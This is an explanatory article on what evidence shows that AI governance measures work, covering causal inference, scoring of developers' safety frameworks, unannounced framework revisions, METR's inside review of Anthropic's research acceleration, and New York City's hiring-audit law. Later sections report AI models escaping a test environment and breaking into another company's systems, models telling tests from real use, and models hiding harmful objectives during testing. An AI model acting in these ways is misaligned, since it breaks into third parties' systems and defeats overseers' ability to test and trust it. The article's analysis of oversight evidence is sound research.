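# What counts as evidence that an AI governance measure works

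## What it means for a governance measure to work

An AI governance measure is a rule, body or procedure set up to change how people develop or use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and universities have adopted many of them over the past decade, usually with the stated aim of making AI safer or fairer. Much less research has gone into whether they succeed. Even for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

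### The measures

An ethics board is a standing group, inside or outside an organisation, that reviews the organisation's AI projects and advises or decides on them. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set one up in 2018 with outside experts as members.

An impact assessment is a structured description, usually written before deployment, of whom a system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete one, in the form of a questionnaire, before putting an automated decision system into service.

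An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give the example of ProPublica, an American newsroom that found racial bias in COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Some audits are internal, done by an organisation's own audit team. Outsiders tend to put little trust in these, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

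A principles document is a public statement of the values that an organisation or profession thinks should guide its work on AI, such as the 2019 ethics guidelines from a European Commission expert group. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) cites that count alongside another researcher's finding of a substantial gap between principle and practice.

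Safety frameworks are newer. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. An early example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2023.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" used as synonyms, and sorted the goals behind them into four groups: to inform people about a system's risks, to evaluate its safeguards, to communicate its effects to others, and to change what the people in charge do. Bogen observed that nearly all of these goals seem to rest on the assumption that the exercise will somehow move institutions to reduce the risks it uncovers, but this is an empirical claim and could be false.

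### Four links from adoption to less harm

Someone who says that a measure works may mean that an organisation adopted it, that people carried it out, that the results changed what developers or managers decided, or that harm fell as a result.

A hypothetical bank uses software to score loan applications in a country that requires a yearly outside audit of such software. Its directors approve and announce an audit policy, so the first link holds. They then put off hiring an auditor for two years, and nobody examines the software during that time.

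Suppose instead that the auditor comes, runs ten thousand old applications through the software, and finds that it turns down creditworthy people from one part of town twice as often as people from elsewhere. The second link holds. But because the law requires an audit and not repairs, the compliance department just files the report, and the bank complies fully without changing its software.

Suppose instead that the head of lending reads the report and orders a new version, which closes the gap in the scores. The third link now holds too. But loan officers in the branches make the final decisions, and they keep refusing the same applicants, so the harm is not reduced.

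Finally, even if wrongful refusals fall, the audit may not be the cause. The software's vendor may have already scheduled the same fix for all its customers.

An audit can work even when it finds nothing, because a bank that knows an auditor is coming may repair its software beforehand. This makes a clean report hard to interpret. The software may have been fine all along, the bank may have fixed it in time, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place.

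Compliance, meaning doing what a measure requires, usually ends at the second link, and so does much of the research. The review of 130 works in *The Moral Check* (2026) found mostly process measures, such as whether a committee met or whether a developer produced a model card (a short document describing a model). It also reports a "near-zero correlation" between paperwork and safety, which is hard to credit because the literature it reviews seldom measures safety outcomes. The comparative case study in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) better illustrates the gap between the first link and the third. Ethics structures were present, but under competitive pressure they differed a good deal in how much they influenced development.

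Evaluators of public policy draw a similar chain, from inputs through outputs and outcomes to impact, and call the full account of it a theory of change. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, advises them to write down the assumption behind each step and why the step might fail. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar approach for AI. For each harm, a regulator would set out how the harm arises, at what point a measure could interrupt it, and what evidence would distinguish between rival explanations.

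The British guidance also separates process evaluations, which examine whether people delivered a measure as intended and what went well or badly, from impact evaluations, which examine what difference the measure made. In the bank's case, a process evaluation would have caught the missing auditor and the filed report, but only an impact evaluation could have accounted for the vendor's fix.

### The outcome nobody observes

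"What difference it made" has an exact meaning in statistics. Let Y₁ be the number of incidents a company has in a given year with an ethics board, and Y₀ the number it would have in that year without one. The causal effect of the board on that company is Y₁ − Y₀. If the company has three incidents with the board and would have had five without it, the effect is minus two.

Nobody can carry out that subtraction, because the company either had a board that year or did not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For a company with a board, the missing number is Y₀, the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. A researcher with better access to the company's records still couldn't observe it, because it never happened.

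Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on can reasonably credit the switch, because the room was dark a second earlier and nothing else happened. The inference would be much weaker if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. The assumption is similarly weak for AI companies. They replace their models, hire new staff and find new customers from one year to the next, so last year's incident count is a poor estimate of this year's Y₀.

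The second way is to estimate the average effect across many companies instead of the effect on one. Researchers subtract the mean outcome among companies without the measure from the mean among companies with it. The difference equals the average effect only if the companies with the measure would have had the same mean outcome as the others had they not adopted it. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that condition.

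Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. An outside audit may achieve a lot compared with no checking, but almost nothing compared with the internal testing a firm would have done anyway. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether audits work only because they are using different baselines.

### Why adopters look better

Suppose there are 100 firms, half of them careful and half careless. A careful firm has two incidents a year and a careless one has six, whether or not it has an ethics board. Of the 50 careful firms, 40 have a board, compared with 10 of the 50 careless firms.

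| | With a board | Without a board |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms (2 incidents each) | 40 | 10 |
| Careless firms (6 incidents each) | 10 | 40 |
| Total incidents | 140 | 260 |
| Incidents per firm | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Firms with boards have 46% fewer incidents per firm, but the boards had no effect on incidents. The gap comes from self-selection, because firms chose whether to have a board, and those that were already more careful were more likely to choose one. Carefulness is a confounder, a factor that influences both who adopts the measure and the outcome.

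Self-selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose boards now prevent a quarter of all incidents, but firms set them up mainly after getting into trouble, so that 40 careless firms and 10 careful ones have them. Firms with boards then average 3.9 incidents and the others 2.8, which makes a useful measure look harmful.

The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a guide that ranks study designs, places comparisons of volunteers with non-volunteers among the weak ones, along with comparisons of early and late adopters. Much of what researchers can observe about AI governance takes this form because firms adopted so many of the measures voluntarily. The measured outcome can also mislead. If a board gives employees somewhere to report problems, recorded incidents may rise while actual incidents fall.

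### Finding a fair comparison

In the table, the difference disappears when careful firms are compared only with careful firms, and careless firms only with careless ones. Researchers do this by matching firms or adjusting statistically for their characteristics, which works to the extent that they can measure the confounder. They can look up a firm's size and sector, but not how careful it is. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluation, adds that the measure must not itself affect the characteristics that researchers adjust for. If boards make firms more careful, then adjusting for how careful firms are after adoption removes part of the effect the study is meant to find.

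A randomised experiment avoids both difficulties. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 100 firms gets a board, each group will have roughly 25 careful and 25 careless firms. If boards have no effect, both groups will average about four incidents. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the boards caused it. Random assignment balances carefulness without anyone having to measure it, and does the same for confounders nobody has thought of.

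*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and report the same 94% accuracy. The first introduced the system in a random order and can compare it with the care that patients received before. In the second, clinicians used it wherever they found it helpful, and the hospital has no comparison group, so only the first hospital can find out what the system changed.

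Regulators seldom assign rules to firms at random, so researchers also look for natural experiments. These are events outside the researchers' control that affected some firms but not comparable others, such as a law that applies on only one side of a border. The standard method for analysing them is difference-in-differences, which a World Bank training presentation explains using profit rates among businesses inside and outside a support programme.

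| | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1.5% | 2.1% | +0.6 points |
| Non-participants | 0.5% | 0.7% | +0.2 points |

Comparing participants before and after the programme gives an estimated effect of 0.6 points, but the pandemic and other programmes fell in the same years. Comparing the two groups only in 2021 gives 1.4 points, but participants were already ahead before the programme began. Subtracting the non-participants' change from the participants' change leaves 0.4 points.

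The answer assumes that, without the programme, both groups would have moved in parallel. This assumption matters a great deal here because both profit rates grew by exactly 40%. The programme's effect was 0.4 points if businesses would otherwise have gained the same number of points, but zero if they would have grown in the same proportion. This problem always arises when groups start far apart, and AI developers differ enormously in size. The UK government therefore counts difference-in-differences as a strong design only where there is good evidence that the two groups moved together in the past.

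### Rare harms and other settings

A fair comparison can still miss a real effect if the sample is small. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose one firm in a hundred has a serious accident each year and audits halve this rate. A one-year trial with 50 audited firms and 50 unaudited firms would record no accidents in either group almost half the time. The researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. So a small trial that finds "no significant effect" on rare accidents is very weak evidence that the measure doesn't work. The UK government warns that small samples also raise the risk of the opposite error, finding an effect that doesn't exist.

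Evaluators can instead measure something more common than accidents, such as how many faults developers fix after an audit. This gives them more cases to study, but the evidence then concerns the third link rather than the fourth.

External validity is how far a finding holds for people, firms or systems outside the study. An experiment with 400 students may give a precise estimate of how an ethics checklist affects students' code but a poor estimate of how it would affect the code of engineers at a frontier developer with a launch date. Making a trial more trustworthy can reduce its external validity, because holding everyone to a strict protocol makes the setting less like ordinary practice.

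### What each kind of evidence can establish

The kinds of study differ in how far along the chain they can reach.

| Evidence | What it can establish at best |
|---|---|
| Scores of public documents | That an organisation adopted a measure, and what it promised |
| Compliance records | That organisations carried the measure out |
| Surveys | What many people report doing, and what they believe works |
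| Case studies | How a measure changed particular decisions, or failed to |
| Before-and-after comparisons | That an outcome changed once the measure was in place |
| Natural experiments | That the measure caused the change, if the comparison group is fair |
| Randomised experiments | The average effect on those who took part |
| Experiments in other industries | That a similar measure can reduce harm somewhere |

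People disagree about how far down this list a government should wait to get before it acts. The list is not a strict ranking, since a randomised experiment measures the size of an effect but often doesn't explain it, and case studies are better at explaining. In a method called process tracing, evaluators study a single case and test whether each step of the supposed mechanism left the traces it should have. This can support a causal claim without measuring the size of the effect. Case studies can also refute a claim quickly. If a company claims that its ethics board has a veto, a single documented launch over the board's objection is enough to refute it.

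## Reviews of frontier AI developers, from public documents and from inside

An AI developer's public documents are the easiest thing about it to study, because researchers can score technical reports and safety frameworks without its permission and ask the same questions about every company. During 2026 a few outside reviewers also worked inside the companies, with access to internal data and staff. They saw far more, but each review covered only one company, and that company had some influence over what the reviewers could publish.

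### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour by having people attack them (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

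Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which leaves unclear, for example, what a company must do to "protect children". The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

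A company that scores zero on an indicator may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public proof. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about the others. For instance, a detailed public account of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The 11 of 16 companies that scored zero on weight security could therefore have anything from excellent protection to none.

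With so few companies, a single judgement can also change an average a lot. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, which has a score of zero in the first average and full marks in the second.

Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, many because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

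These scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. But both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would be self-selection again. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so even OpenAI may have been doing most of these things already. The researchers recommend that signatories of future commitments report what they did within six months, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

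### The safety frameworks

Safety frameworks deal more specifically with severe risks. Twelve developers had published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of harm, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones, so a developer that says it "may consider" pausing a project scores lower than one that says it will.

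Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. It is fairer to compare developers with what other AI developers already do. A company that matched the best score any developer got on each criterion would reach 54%, so a typical developer could triple its score by copying provisions its competitors have already published.

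The researchers acknowledge that they scored what developers wrote, and a developer may do more than it writes down or less than it promises. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A developer can also score points for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. It could earn marks for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. The scoring also involves judgement by people with some stake in the field. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

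Eight companies appear in both studies, and they rank in nearly the same order, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top and Cohere at the bottom. This suggests that the scores measure something stable, but that may just be how thoroughly a company documents its work, since both studies rely on the companies' own writing. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%, because Meta's framework is worded more firmly on some points.

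### Revisions that nobody announces

A score goes out of date when a developer rewrites its framework. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and examined how much of each rewrite the developer described in its own account, such as a changelog or blog post.

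Zhu's unit is the single commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice. A change to a commitment is material if it alters how the commitment binds, for instance by narrowing its scope, raising a threshold or turning "must" into "may". The change is announced if the developer's account tells the reader what changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account only points to the commitment, or to the general type of commitment, and it is silent if the account doesn't mention it at all. Let M be the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partly announced ones. The silent revision rate then has a strict and a lenient form:

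Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The developers published an account of eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 118 were not announced and 134 were only partly announced. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 30% if partly announced changes are excluded and 64% if they are included.

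One change concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020–2024. Although the company's announcement of the next version described its thresholds as "sharpened", that version dropped the factor of two and the dates.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. This figure leaves out the 173 new commitments developers added, which have no earlier version to trace. With these included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Whether the frameworks have become weaker overall depends on how much the lost commitments mattered compared with the new ones, which these counts don't measure.

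Readers do seem less likely to be told about a weakening than a strengthening. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer any intention to hide the weakenings, since changelog writers may just be keen on the new parts.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the coding, most of which was done by AI. A Claude model first coded the 710 rows using a written codebook, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. The same model recoded everything three times, fresh copies of it blindly recoded 249 disputed rows, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. The coders agreed well on which changes were material, but less on which ones a developer had announced. On the hardest cases in the sample, the two other models' agreement with the final codes was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is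 below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Most of that disagreement was about the line between announced and partly announced, which affects only the strict rate. The lenient rate has a similar weakness, because an earlier round of checks moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced, which alone lowers it by about 21 points. Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wrote the revisions that contain 165 of the 392 changes. A second human coder would probably reach the same broad finding but might get different percentages.

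The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more widely. It scores developers annually on 100 indicators, which Wang and colleagues describe as spanning the data and computing power behind a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its use in society. According to Zhu, the index shows transparency declining after an initial improvement. This matters for every study that relies on public documents, because a company that publishes less scores lower even if its conduct stays the same, and outsiders can't tell whether its conduct has worsened.

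### When the documents become law

California and the European Union have given safety frameworks legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text and a justification. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, log how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

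Zhu found that, by the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% were in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had no effect, let alone that it backfired. The developers may also have complied fully, because the law requires them to justify their changes but not to list them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change and its direction. A published redline, which marks every edit, would meet that requirement. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but it didn't for its largest one, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent.

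Adopting a framework, and even following it, may also achieve less than it seems to. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and describe most risk management as still voluntary. They warn governments of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. This is a serious problem for frameworks in particular, because their strictest rules usually apply only once a test has shown that a model is dangerous. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

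### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold that uses the same factor of two that Google DeepMind dropped. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Nobody can tell from public documents whether Anthropic has reached it, because the evidence lies in unreleased models and in how the staff work.

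METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside attempt to measure how much a frontier developer's research is speeding up. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepts free use of developers' models but no payment from them.

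METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Its main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

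This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and the counterfactual is how fast Anthropic would have improved without help from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the 1.9 estimate implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling, while the top of the confidence interval implies about 2.4 times. The evidence could therefore put Anthropic on either side of its threshold, especially if only the AI-driven part of the speed-up counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

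METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published version of its review of Anthropic. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and its stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the details. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the main question.

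The terms of these reviews differ. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, for its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

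Inside access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. The public report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to a doubling, which someone scoring only the public report could not have discovered.

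METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day as the larger assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Did the review change Anthropic's position?

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had reported that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the assessment covered a single model, while the announcement was about where the research is heading.

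METR's reviewers spent eleven weeks at the company and published a conclusion less reassuring than the company's own. Within a week, the company changed its position. If the review caused the change, this would be an example of the third link in the chain, where a review's results alter what the people in charge decide. But there are other explanations.

Anthropic was already moving in this direction. In an earlier version of the filing, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported a similar warning on 2 November, three days before METR published. METR may still have influenced Anthropic before publishing, because Anthropic had to see METR's text beforehand to redact it, and METR's staff had been asking questions since August.

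Both organisations were also looking at the same data. Anthropic had privately called a doubling plausible by August, and Mowshowitz notes that newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The company could have reached the same conclusion without outside reviewers.

Because of the share sale, Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the disclosure whatever METR found. A company that sells shares to the public can face legal claims if it leaves out important facts. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to slow down, and the announcement supports that case.

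The public record fits all of these explanations, and several could be true at once. METR probably didn't start the process, since Anthropic was considering the possibility before the reviewers had finished, but it may have sped it up. Process tracing could help, because dated drafts of the filing, or minutes of the meeting where executives decided, might show whether anyone cited METR's findings and whether the text changed afterwards.

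Earlier reviews left a clearer record. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, then received a revised version dated 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match it. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic risk report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. Exchanges like these can improve how a company argues for the safety of its models without necessarily affecting how it trains or releases them.

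### Compliance reviews and embedded assessors

Scoring developers' frameworks can't show whether developers keep their promises. A third-party compliance review is meant to show this by having an outsider check whether a developer does what its own framework requires. Illinois has made a version of this mandatory in SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks. Such audits should produce much better evidence on the second link, whether people carry a measure out. But their value will depend on how specific the developers' frameworks are. An auditor can establish that a company failed to run a test it had promised, but would struggle to establish that it broke a promise to take action "as appropriate".

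*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually while they work in the developer's offices. These evaluators can follow up surprises, talk to staff and examine live systems that a company could not safely share remotely. Reviewers have used this kind of access to test a developer's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities that the developer had not known about.

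Even reviewers working on site can have limited access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

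The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress. Those developer reports could be the most useful part for studying whether oversight works, because they would show what reviewers asked for and what the developer then did. Reviewers would still get credit for some changes that the developer had planned anyway, like the vendor's fix in the bank example. Assessors could reduce this problem by asking for a list of planned changes before they share their findings.

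### From conduct to risk

An assessor with full access could establish that a developer follows its framework in every detail. Concluding that this lowers risk requires a further assumption. Stelling and colleagues state it when they write that raising typical frameworks to the level of the best existing provisions could be a substantial safety improvement, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Neither their study nor the others tested this assumption.

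Reviewers often can't observe the risk. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides a harmful objective during testing leaves the same test record as a model that never had one, so more testing of the same kind can't distinguish them. Examining a model's internal workings might, and they cite detectors that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But these methods require access to the model's weights, which outside reviewers rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu therefore think that laws such as SB 53 presume evidence that independent reviewers can't currently obtain.

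The other part is the lack of a fair comparison. OpenAI had the highest score for its White House commitments and the second highest for its framework, and its models then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI builds some of the most capable models, so it has more opportunities for such incidents than most developers, and it let outsiders investigate, so the public knows more about what happened. Its record is therefore not evidence that good frameworks cause break-ins. Model capability is a confounder, and a dozen companies are too few to adjust for it with any confidence.

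Companies without frameworks also make a poor comparison group. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised a framework in Seoul but had not published one, and others, such as DeepSeek, that never signed the commitment. These companies differ from the twelve with frameworks in their home countries, the models they build and the laws they face, and any of these differences could affect how much harm they cause. Legal thresholds that bring some developers under a rule and leave similar ones out could eventually provide closer matches.

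## Compliance records: New York City's audit law for hiring software

Laws that require outside audits of frontier AI developers are too new to have left much of a record. However, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It applies to employers across the city and makes them publish their results, so researchers could hope to study hundreds of organisations instead of a dozen. Wright and colleagues found few audits and could learn little from them about whether hiring had become fairer.

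### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. A typical example is a program that scores every job application out of 100.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no other financial stake in the company. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten days' notice, according to the official bill summary quoted by CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry. They can ask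 for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The employer largely decides whether the law applies to it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. If two employers buy the same scoring program, one might give the score 40% of the weight, with 30% each for an interview and references, while the other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, and applicants cannot tell which kind of employer they are applying to.

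The law also does not require any particular result. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men complies with Local Law 144 if it publishes that fact, though it may still be breaking other laws. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes New York rules under which an employer can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effect unless the tool is job-related and no less discriminatory practice would serve the same business need.

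Wright and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this design. If job seekers can see how a tool treats people like them, they can avoid employers with bad results, which gives employers and software vendors a reason to make their tools fairer. This only works if employers publish the results and job seekers find and understand them.

### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio:

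Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants advance, the selection rates are 50% and 45%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

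Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If 35 women advanced instead of 45, the ratio would be 0.7, below the threshold. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it can mislead in small samples. If 50 men and 50 women applied and a tool gave each applicant a 50% chance of advancing, one sex's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time.

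Many tools score applicants without selecting them, so auditors of these tools replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss large disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers. If 50 of each sex score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1, even if all ten interviews go to men.

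### Looking for the audits

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The researchers don't conclude from this that most of the employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use hiring software, or might not rely on it enough for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have completed an audit but not published the results, or posted them somewhere the students didn't find. A missing notice might have gone out by email, which the law permits. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". The share of covered employers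 that had published an audit could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that had published one.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. Published audits may therefore show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

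Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer. By early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits if each combination of a tool and a type of job is counted separately. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The real shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest, because much of that software would not meet the law's definition and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

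The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central archive. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could check their data against it.

### What the audits contain

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown separately, treating a tool's results by sex and by race as two sets. Of these sets, 23% included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest had no clear pattern.

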